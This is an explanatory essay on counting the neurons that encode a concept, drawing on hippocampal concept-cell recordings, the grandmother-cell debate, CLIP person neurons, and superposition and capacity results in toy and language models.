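A model with one population of cells doesn't fit the hippocampal data, because too many units responded to no pictures and too many responded to several (one responded to 12). A model with two populations fits well. In it, about 7% of the cells each respond to 2.6% of the pictures, and the other 93% each respond to only 0.1%. This model also fits data from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area, but it fits data from the parahippocampal cortex poorly.

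Out of every 100,000 hippocampal cells, the fitted values imply that a typical picture activates 182 of the 7,000 less selective cells and 93 of the 93,000 very selective ones. About two-thirds of the cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston would therefore belong to the small, less selective group, which responds to many other things as well, so the total is hardly a count of "Jennifer Aniston cells".

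The two populations may not be two biological types. Magyar and Collins point out that cells that almost never respond to famous people might respond much more often to musical tunes, and vice versa. In that case, a cell's apparent selectivity would depend on the kind of stimulus the researcher chose.

### Do people who matter more get more cells?

Researchers in these experiments have about half an hour per session and want to find responses, so they interview the patient and include pictures of relatives, favourite celebrities and familiar places. These pictures are far from a random sample of what the patient knows. If they activate more cells than other pictures would, the estimates above are too high for concepts in general.

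Rey and colleagues infer that the more personally relevant a picture is, the more neurons encode it. They cite a 2009 study by Viskontas and colleagues, in which neurons were most likely to respond to pictures of the patients themselves, their families and the researchers running the experiments. Celebrities came next, and unfamiliar faces last. Rey and colleagues suggest that relevant people bring up more memories and associations.

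This ranking is the closest the brain recordings come to supporting a link between unit counts and salience. The patients had never met the researchers before coming to hospital, yet the researchers ranked with family. If the count reflected only years of exposure, celebrities would have ranked above the researchers. The number of responding cells can apparently change quickly when someone becomes part of a patient's daily life.

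But the ranking compares groups of pictures, and it doesn't separate relevance from familiarity or recent contact. Waydo and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons may signal that a stimulus is familiar or recent, whoever it shows. A stronger response can also push more cells over the threshold even if no additional cells have begun to respond. The patients only had to say whether each picture contained a person, and nobody tested salience directly by making concepts compete.

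Rey and colleagues also report a neuron that responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, in a patient who said they weren't very interested in the royal family. They speculate that the group of cells for the couple might have shrunk after the wedding. This is reasonable, but recording a single cell once can't show whether a group grows or shrinks.

### What a selective cell proves

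In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that the brain uses grandmother cells. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes Bowers's definition of localist coding, in which a neuron "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. An observer can then interpret that neuron's output on its own. Localists would expect to find a cell that responds selectively to Halle Berry across photographs, drawings and text. Roy also counts cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses, as grandmother cells.

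Roy cites an estimate that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe have this kind of abstract response, but the percentage depends heavily on the denominator. In the 2005 recordings, 51 units responded consistently to different views of one person or thing, which is 39% of the 132 responsive units but only 5% of the 993 recorded.

Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that Bowers had taken too narrow a view of distributed representations. A memory model by John Hopfield, which Collins and Jin describe, shows how a distributed code can produce cells that look like grandmother cells. It has 1,000 neurons in 50 sets of 20. Each set stands for one property of a person, such as their name, and each neuron in the set stands for one of 20 possible values. No neuron represents a particular person, and each responds to about 5% of people. Yet if a researcher showed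 the model 20 random people, about 59% of the neurons that responded would respond to only one of them.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman also published a reply to Bowers. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already given three reasons in 2005 to doubt that a cell codes for only one thing: some units responded to two different people, the sessions covered a tiny part of what a patient knows, and the researchers had found effective pictures surprisingly quickly. The third reason is the strongest. If a patient knows 20,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one, then researchers testing 42 cells with 88 pictures should find about 0.18 responsive cells per session, or one every five or six sessions. Waydo and colleagues found an average of 7.9 per session. Choosing familiar pictures would raise the expected number somewhat, but probably not more than 40-fold.

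Critics also object that the brain has too few neurons for every experience to have its own. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, replies that the theory was only ever about familiar things. Collins and Jin argue that a system that describes whatever is in view needs a distributed code because its possible inputs are practically unlimited, but a memory system only needs cells for what it has stored. They conclude that the 2005 data are compatible with grandmother cells once one allows for two populations of cells and for the silent cells that electrodes miss.

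The number of cells that respond to one person doesn't settle this dispute, although people often cite figures in the millions as if it did. Collins and Jin allow a group of cells to share one meaning. If a billion neurons were divided equally among 20,000 things, and each neuron responded to only one thing, each thing would still have 50,000 neurons. Only evidence that single cells code for several different things would count against localist coding.

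That is hard to test, because researchers can disagree about what a cell codes for. The Jennifer Aniston neuron later responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The cell may help code for both people, or, in an interpretation Magyar and Collins raise, it might code for a memory of an episode that both actresses bring to mind. The second interpretation keeps the idea of one meaning per cell by changing this cell's meaning from a person to a memory. Magyar and Collins think that even the very sparse cells respond too often for a strict version of the theory. If the brain stores a million concepts, including single memories, their estimates imply that the number of concepts active at once, multiplied by the number each cell codes for, is about 600. So either each cell codes for many concepts or a picture activates many concepts together.

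Related concepts share cells. Gastaldi and colleagues cite an estimate that the groups for two associated concepts have 4–5% of their cells in common, compared with less than 1% for two arbitrary ones. At 2.3 million cells per concept, a 4–5% overlap is roughly 92,000 to 115,000 cells, while independent groups would share about 5,300 by chance. Separate counts for Aniston and Kudrow would therefore count some neurons twice. In the model that Gastaldi and colleagues built, overlap lets one concept activate another, but above a limit (22% in one version) the network can no longer recall the two separately.

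More recent recordings make it even harder to give a cell one fixed label. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons in 12 patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three of them also responded, after a delay, to pictures of other things, but only when the task required a comparison with the neuron's preferred concept. A count of the cells that respond to a picture during this task could therefore include cells that respond because the patient is thinking of something else.

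*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) reports on 721 neurons from 24 people who had to remember and match pictures. A decoding model showed that information about five visual categories was spread across groups of neurons and carried partly by the timing of their spikes. This is compatible with the existence of concept cells, since a broad category may be encoded differently from a single person. But a neuron can contribute to such a code without ever responding strongly enough to be counted as a concept cell.

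### Person neurons in CLIP

Researchers found artificial neurons that resemble concept cells in the image-and-text model CLIP. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Every CLIP model they examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. Whether another person had one varied between models, and seemed to depend on how often that person appeared in the training data and how strongly people reacted to them.

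These observations link whether a person has a neuron to frequency and emotional impact, but they do not measure the model's attitude to anyone. The paper's evidence of bias came from associations such as the one between "Terrorist" and "Muslims". The Trump neuron also responds, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence. Whether Pence has a neuron in CLIP therefore depends on the threshold and on what one takes the neuron to represent, much as it does for Lisa Kudrow in the hippocampus.

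## How the same computation can use few units or many

In a localist code, thousands of cells can share one meaning, but it is unclear what the extra cells contribute. A single neuron is enough to prove that, in an artificial network, they may contribute nothing.

### Copying a neuron

Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs with weights 2 and −1, and passes its activation to the next layer with an outgoing weight of 6. Inputs of 3 and 2 give it an activation of 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, so it contributes 6 × 4 = 24 to the next layer. Now replace it with four copies that have the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of only 1.5. Each copy has an activation of 4, and together they contribute 4 × 1.5 × 4 = 24. If the inputs are 1 and 5, the weighted sum is negative, and the original and the copies are all silent. In general, for a neuron with activation *h* and outgoing weight *w*, *k* copies give

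$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{w}{k}\,h = w\,h$$

This is true for every input and every activation function, so the two networks always produce the same output. If the original was the only French neuron, the new network has four, or a thousand if someone makes that many copies. It is no better at French and was trained on no more French text. Someone could also copy the French neuron but not the German one, which would change how the two languages rank by number of neurons.

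Engineers have deliberately copied units to avoid training every large network from scratch. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) took a small trained image classifier and copied randomly chosen units. They divided those units' outgoing weights by the number of copies, so that the network's output stayed the same, and then continued training. The wider network reached the same final accuracy as a network of the same size trained from random weights, but faster.

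Random copying affects concepts unevenly. If a layer grows from 100 units to 200 in this way, about 37 of the original units get no copy and about 26 get two or more. Two concepts that began with one unit each could end up with one and four.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use two further ways to alter a ReLU network without changing its output. One is to add a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Such a neuron could respond only to French, and so pass any test of selectivity, without having any effect. The other is to divide a neuron's incoming weights by some positive number and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Dividing by 10 would reduce an activation of 4 to 0.4, which a rule with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss. Rules that use a threshold of zero, or a separate threshold for each unit, avoid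 this problem.

Ablation identifies the neuron with no outgoing weight, because switching it off changes nothing. It is less informative when a neuron has been split into four copies, because switching off one copy removes a quarter of the original neuron's contribution, and switching off all four has the same effect as switching off the original.

### Rotating the axes

Rotating a layer's activations changes what each unit responds to, but not the number of units. For example, a layer might have one neuron for French and one for cooking. A French text that isn't about cooking gives the activations (5, 0), and an English recipe gives (0, 5). One rotation replaces the two values *a* and *b* with 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* and −0.8*a* + 0.6*b*. The activations for the French text become (3, −4), and those for the recipe become (4, 3).

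No information is lost. A later layer can recover the old French value by taking 0.6 times the first number minus 0.8 times the second, which gives 5 for the French text and 0 for the recipe. But the layer now has two units that each respond to both French and cooking, instead of one French unit. The count for French is two if the rule includes polysemantic units, and zero if it doesn't.

In a network without activation functions, there is even more freedom. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of two successive layers, and *Q* is any matrix that has an inverse, then

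$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

so the network computes the same thing for every choice of *Q*, although the activations between the layers may look completely different. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights for which the activations, plotted together, formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly. They did something similar with a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits. Its activations on 1,024 training images came to resemble a picture of two elephants, while its predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set.

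Network Dissection counts the concepts that have at least one matching unit, and it can be used to measure how a rotation affects a real network. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, which had 256 units, of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. When they applied partial rotations, larger ones reduced the number more.

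The rotation barely reduced the accuracy the network could reach. Zhou and colleagues took a version of AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy, froze its lower layers, and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% when the upper layers received the original activations and to 51.7% when they received rotated ones.

This experiment also shows that training had evidently aligned concepts with individual neurons much more often than would happen by chance. If concepts were equally likely to line up with any direction, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many did.

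The activation function is probably part of the reason. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it matters whether a rotation comes before or after it. If the weighted sums for the French neuron and the cooking neuron are 5 and −5, ReLU turns them into 5 and 0, and the signal for French survives. A rotation before ReLU could change the sums to −1 and −7, which ReLU would turn into zeros, losing the signal. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations after ReLU, so the next layer could undo the rotation. In general, a ReLU network's neurons can't be replaced with rotated ones without changing the function it computes, so counting neurons is less arbitrary than counting along randomly chosen axes. Copying neurons can still change the count, though, and it works with any activation function.

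### Differences that training produces

All of these networks are artificial constructions, but several experiments suggest that ordinary training often doesn't settle on a standard number of units either.

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, trained image classifiers with a wide last layer before the output, then switched off all but a random subset of that layer's neurons without retraining. A network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes needed only about 100 of its 512 neurons in this layer to classify almost all of its training images correctly. A network for 100 classes needed about 200 of 1,024, and one that told odd digits from even ones needed about 50 of 512. Such a subset also predicted the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly, with small errors that looked like independent noise.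 The ten-class network therefore had room for about five versions of the same information, which Doimo and colleagues call clones.

The clones are not exact copies, and having more of them helps because the network averages out their noise. As the layer got wider, test error approached a floor, and the error above that floor shrank roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the width. Doubling the width would double the number of clones but reduce the error above the floor by only about 29%. If each clone has its own units for a concept, the number of units encoding that concept would also double.

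Clones appeared only when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and continued until the network made no errors on its training images. A network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, still misclassified about 8% of its training images and had no clones, even with 8,192 neurons in the layer. Large models that don't fit their training data perfectly may therefore lack this kind of redundancy.

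Zhou and colleagues also found that the number of detectors could change a lot while accuracy barely changed. When they removed AlexNet's later layers and widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, many more concepts had a detector, but accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training.

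Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) give an even clearer case in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They generated data with 512 features, about eight of which were present at a time, and compressed each example into 64 numbers. They then trained a small network with 1,024 neurons to recover which features were present and how strongly. Because the researchers had created the features, they could check exactly what each neuron responded to. They counted a neuron as monosemantic, or dedicated to one feature, if that feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response across all features.

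The number of dedicated neurons depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Networks trained with low learning rates had many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. In the network trained with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one dedicated neuron and another five had two. The networks still reached the same loss, so they were equally good at the task.

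Jermyn and colleagues could also control the outcome by changing the neurons' starting offsets. A neuron adds its offset (usually called a bias, though this report uses that word in a different sense) to its weighted sum before applying ReLU. The researchers started the offsets at about −1, so that no neuron fired at first, and let them drift slowly upwards until neurons began to fire. With this one change, the networks ended up with mostly dedicated neurons at every learning rate, and their loss was about the same or slightly lower.

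The number of dedicated neurons did sometimes matter, however. In networks with 256 to 512 neurons, the versions with more dedicated neurons did slightly worse, but in networks with more neurons than features they did slightly better. More dedicated neurons also went with lower loss on a harder task involving absolute values. And when a feature had two neurons instead of one, the network was better at distinguishing a faint signal of that feature from interference by other features.

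### An easy feature and a hard one

A network can also give very different amounts of activity to two features that it computes equally well, as in the earlier example of an easy feature and a hard one. That example comes from a series of experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). Each input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network had a separate output for each feature.

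The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. The variance due to the easy feature continued to grow long after the network had mastered it, and grew most while the network was learning the hard one. Fewer units contributed to representing the hard feature. In one network examined unit by unit, the units that ended up carrying the most information about the hard feature had initially responded most to the easy one. Most of them still did, so a researcher who gave each unit a single label would probably call them units for the easy feature.

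Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the order of learning fully accounted for this gap. They trained some networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance.

Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in different ways. For example, it can work out whether a sum is odd through various intermediate steps, and the activity for those steps may not track the final answer. When Lampinen and colleagues included all activity related to the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases it slightly reversed. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together. So how much activity a feature appears to get depends on when the network learned it and whether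 the researcher includes the intermediate steps.

The easy feature doesn't always dominate. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, some training methods eventually gave the hard feature a slight advantage. Among image classifiers, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly, but networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape most strongly, although they had learned colour first. When the images also contained distracting objects, the networks with shortcut connections represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

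Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the variance a feature explained was related to how accurately the network reported that feature, using language-like tasks on which the networks were not perfect. They found no clear correlation across repeated training runs, but accuracy varied little between runs, so the experiment could have missed a modest one.

The results for salience better support the inference from size. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well, then tested them on examples where the two features no longer went together. The classifiers relied much more on the easy feature when both had predicted the label well, and about equally on the two when both had predicted it poorly. A feature that accounts for more of the variance in the activations can therefore have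 more influence on whatever is later trained on them. But this experiment compared shares of variance, not numbers of units, and the copying argument shows that the number of units can change without changing what the next layer receives.

In a steering experiment on the original network, however, Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction for one feature until the network changed its answer. They could reverse the answers for either feature without affecting those for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push, even though it accounted for less of the variance.

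In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues extend the problem to comparisons between whole networks. A network trained on both features had activity patterns very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy feature and very different from those of one trained only on the hard feature, even though it could do everything either of them could.

Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate result is scrambled, so a test for units that respond to a concept could find none, even if the calculation used the concept at every step. Such calculations are generally too slow for practical use, and they suggest that similar limits push real networks towards simpler formats.

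### Why a count could still be evidence

Training starts from particular weights, changes them in small steps and often penalises large ones, so it may favour some networks over others that compute the same function. If it does, the number of units encoding a concept could correlate with the concept's frequency or the model's ability, even though neither determines that number.

Braun and colleagues identify one such pressure. They calculated how random noise in the weights affects linear networks. The least affected solutions keep activations and outgoing weights small, and in all of these the training data determine how similar the activations for any two inputs are. This could help explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other. But rotating such a solution preserves these similarities and leaves it equally robust, so robustness to noise doesn't determine how many units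 in a linear network respond to a concept.

In ReLU networks, Braun and colleagues found that noise in the weights did more harm after they had copied neurons, though averaging over the copies softened the effect. This doesn't necessarily favour fewer units, because they reduced only the outgoing weights of the copies. Spreading the reduction over the incoming and outgoing weights removes at least one reason to prefer a single neuron. The neuron at the start of this section had weights of 2, −1 and 6, whose squares add up to 41. Four copies with weights of 1, −0.5 and 3 have the same total effect, and their squares also add up to 4 × 10.25 = 41. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squares, so the penalty is the same for one neuron or four.

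Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random weights. All three networks had an accuracy of about 50%, with similar numbers of detectors and of distinct concepts detected. The overall count is therefore fairly stable when the training procedure is fixed. The number of units for a single concept, such as dogs, could still vary between runs, and the results with batch normalisation show how much the total can change with the procedure. Counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks with the same architecture and training method, and any link to ability or frequency has to be measured across many concepts.

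## How a network with too few dimensions divides them among concepts

The image classifiers with clones had more neurons than they needed, but language models probably have too few dimensions to give each concept its own. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that these models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. When features outnumber dimensions, a network has to leave some features out or have them share dimensions, and either changes how many units respond to a concept.

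### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a network has a single number *h* to store two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). It can store the first feature exactly and ignore the second, or store the difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The difference is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A ReLU on *h* then recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on −*h* recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because *h* is 0, just as it is when neither is present.

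If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, ignoring the second feature gives an average squared error of *p*. Storing the difference between the features gives an error on both when they occur together, which averages 2*p*². Storing the difference therefore gives a smaller error only when *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.1, its error is 0.02, compared with 0.1 for ignoring the second feature. At *p* = 0.6, its error is 0.72, compared with 0.6.

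Sharing also depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout of *h* can explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A researcher using a linear readout would find both features poorly represented, even if the network could recover them almost perfectly.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on a larger version of this problem. Each input is a list *x* of *n* features. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

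$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature *i* in the compressed space, and *b* is a list of offsets. Training minimises the reconstruction error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Importance stands for how much a feature helps with the training task. For example, floppy ears would be important to an image classifier that tells dog breeds apart.

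When a network has only two dimensions for five features of different importance, the number of features it stores depends on how rare they are. If every feature is present in every input, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and leaves out the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, the network stores the four most important ones in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, the network stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

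Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two costs. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out. The second is the loss from interference, which occurs when two directions overlap, so that a readout of one feature also picks up some of the other. In this version, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss.

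The ReLU reduces the error that interference causes. If the five directions of the pentagon have length 1 and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and an offset of −0.31 removes the two readings of 0.31, though it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. When several features are present at once, their interference can add up, which is why superposition works best for rare features.

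### What superposition does to a count of units

If the pentagon's first direction lines up with one of the layer's two neurons, the first feature affects only that neuron, while the other four each affect both. Counting the neurons each feature affects therefore gives a total of nine units in a two-neuron layer. The first feature is as prominent as the others, and rotating the pentagon by a few degrees would raise that feature's count from one to two.

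The same thing happens in a trained network with far more features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a layer of 50 ReLU neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 features, each present in 2% of inputs. The trained layer used five to seven neurons for each feature, and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. The neuron counts for the 100 features therefore add up to about 550, eleven times the number of neurons in the layer.

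In this network, only a combination of neurons identified a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons. The network's strongest output was then always the one for the second feature.

These results come from a network trained to minimise the average fourth power of its errors, which penalises large errors heavily. When trained with the usual squared error, the same architecture computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the other half. Since 50 neurons are just enough for 50 features, each computed feature presumably had one neuron. If so, one neuron per feature gave perfect results, while the five to seven per feature in the fourth-power network gave approximate values that were systematically too small. All 100 features were equally common and equally important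 in both cases, so the number of neurons for a feature depended on the training loss and on chance.

Finding polysemantic units does not prove that a network has too few dimensions, because they can also result from a rotation. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units appeared even though every feature could have had its own neuron. The random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for several features, and training did not separate them.

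### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use a measure that avoids double counting. The capacity of a feature is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The numerator depends only on the length of the feature's direction. The denominator adds up the squared overlaps between that direction and every direction in the layer, including itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In a pair of opposite directions of equal length, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. In the pentagon, the squares of the five readings above add up to 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1 / 2.5 = 0.4. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, and the five in the pentagon reach that limit of 2.

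Capacity depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change it. Each feature in the pentagon therefore has a capacity of 0.4 whether it affects one neuron or two. As with the two 100-neuron networks described earlier, a feature with a full dimension could affect one neuron or a hundred, so neither a feature's capacity nor its unit count determines the other.

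Capacity also doesn't measure how well the network can recover a feature. If two features had the same direction instead of opposite ones, each would still have a capacity of 0.5, but later layers couldn't distinguish between them.

### How training divides the capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a budget. They assume that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, so the best network uses all of its *D* dimensions. Now suppose that 0.01 more capacity for feature A would lower the loss by 0.03, and that taking 0.01 from feature B would raise it by only 0.01. Moving that capacity from B to A would improve the network. Such transfers stop helping when a little more capacity is worth equally much for every feature that has a share. If $\mu$ is this common marginal benefit, the best division satisfies

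$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} \;\begin{cases} \le \mu & \text{if } C_i = 0 \\ = \mu & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1 \\ \ge \mu & \text{if } C_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

The top line covers features for which even the first small amount of capacity is worth too little, and the bottom line covers features that would benefit from more capacity but already have a whole dimension. Features share dimensions only if each extra amount of capacity helps less than the last. If each extra amount helped more, giving one feature a whole dimension would always be better than splitting it, and every capacity would be 0 or 1.

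*Spectral Superposition* (2026) supports the assumption that networks use all their dimensions. In 3,200 training runs of the model by Elhage and colleagues, the concepts' capacities added up to nearly the number of dimensions.

To get numbers, Scherlis and colleagues use a model that has to output $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. It has only *D* neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features. The features are independent, with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and the same kurtosis *k*, which here is the average of $x_i^4$. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and features that are usually zero have a higher one. If a feature is equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero when it is nonzero, its kurtosis is 1.8 divided by the probability that it is nonzero. A kurtosis of 9 then means that each feature is nonzero in 20% of inputs.

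With $n_i$ for the squared length of a feature's direction, the average loss is

$$L = \sum_i \left[\, 2n_i^2\left(\frac{1}{C_i} - 1\right) + (k-1)(v_i - n_i)^2 \right]$$

For a given capacity, the best length satisfies $n_i\left((k-3) + 2/C_i\right) = (k-1)v_i$. The marginal benefit of capacity is $2n_i^2/C_i^2$, so it is equal for all sharing features when $n_i/C_i$ has the same value, $\lambda$, for each of them. Substituting $n_i = \lambda C_i$ gives

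$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

A feature gets no capacity if this value is negative and one full dimension if it exceeds 1. The capacities must add up to $D$, which determines $\lambda$.

Take six features, three neurons and a kurtosis of 9. Five features have an importance of 1, and the remaining one has an importance of *V*. While all six share, the formula becomes $C_i = \frac{4}{3}v_i/\lambda - \frac{1}{3}$. The capacities must add up to 3, so $\frac{4}{3}(5+V)/\lambda - 2 = 3$, and solving for $\lambda$ gives

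$$C_1 = \frac{5V}{5+V} - \frac{1}{3}$$

The other five features divide the rest equally.

| Importance *V* | Capacity of this feature | Capacity of each other feature |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.40 |

The feature gets no capacity until its importance reaches about 0.36. At about 1.82 it has a full dimension, and greater importance adds no more capacity.

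### What a feature's share reveals about its importance

In this model, a feature's capacity, meaning its share of the dimensions, reflects its importance to the training loss only in a middle range. A feature with a full dimension could be twice or a hundred times as important as the others, and one with no capacity could be worthless or a third as important as the rest. Even within the middle range, capacity isn't proportional to importance, since doubling the importance from 0.5 to 1 roughly quadruples the capacity.

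The width of the range depends on how rare the features are. If they were present in 2% of inputs instead of 20%, the same formula would give a range from about 0.04 to 2.42. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, there is no such range, and the three most important features get one dimension each. A feature's share also depends on how many features compete for the dimensions. Six equally important features in three dimensions get 0.5 each, but twelve would get 0.25. So a feature can have different shares in two models even if it is equally important in both.

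The smooth rise with importance may also be specific to this model. When Scherlis and colleagues ran Elhage and colleagues' model, a feature's capacity stayed close to 0.5 over a wide range of importance, because features tended to form opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, some features still shared a dimension when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. Capacity was therefore a poor guide to importance in that model, even in the middle range.

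Equally important features can also get different shares of the dimensions. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models with 10,000 equally important and equally common features, about 50 of which were present at a time. Narrow models represented one group of features about equally well and practically ignored the rest. Since the features were interchangeable, which group a feature joined can only have depended on the random starting weights and training samples. As the models got wider, the ignored group shrank and finally disappeared. When some features were more common than others, the models were more likely to represent the common ones and gave them more space.

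Training also affects how many features a network represents. Liu and colleagues varied weight decay in toy models while keeping the data the same. With strong weight decay, the models represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones. With the opposite setting, which pushes every feature's vector towards a length of 1, they represented nearly all of the features.

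All of these models have a single compressed layer and independent features, but in real text, features often occur together. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated features had overlapping directions, and the overlap helped the network reconstruct them. The capacity formula treats every overlap as a loss, so such features would have low capacities even though the overlap was useful.

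### Measuring superposition in real models

Researchers know every feature in a toy model and can read each feature's direction off the weights, but in a real model they first have to decide what the features are. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into predictions. They examined four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

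If many features share a space evenly, the average squared overlap between their directions should be about one divided by the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Their toy model also predicts that the part of the loss that depends on model size is inversely proportional to width. In the language models, it was inversely proportional to width to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This is reasonable evidence for superposition in the output head, but it doesn't cover other layers or features more abstract than tokens.

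The pattern of overlaps is weaker evidence that training has produced an efficient arrangement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, calculated the least interference possible for a given number of features and dimensions. The interference between randomly chosen directions was within 0.05% of that minimum.

Borobia and colleagues also measured how evenly 40 matrices from published models and SAEs divide their dimensions. They used leverage as each direction's share. The leverages of all the directions add up to the number of dimensions, and *Spectral Superposition* shows that a feature's capacity cannot exceed its leverage. Leverage typically varied by 0.5% to 2% of its average among random directions, but by 9% to 47% in the published matrices. To check whether SAE training causes the unevenness, Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs for a trained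 language model with SAEs for a copy with random weights. Leverage varied by only 6% to 8% for the random copy, whose SAEs had close to the minimum interference in all ten layers tested.

The unevenness therefore seems to reflect something the model learned, although this comparison covers only one model. Borobia and colleagues did not test whether the directions with larger shares belong to more important or more frequent features, and inferring importance from size depends on that link.

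Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a whole layer represents. They run an SAE on the layer and calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The number of "effective features" is then

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Ten equally active latents count as ten, but two latents with 90% and 10% of the activity count as about 1.4. In toy models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

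The absolute numbers are much less certain for real models. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

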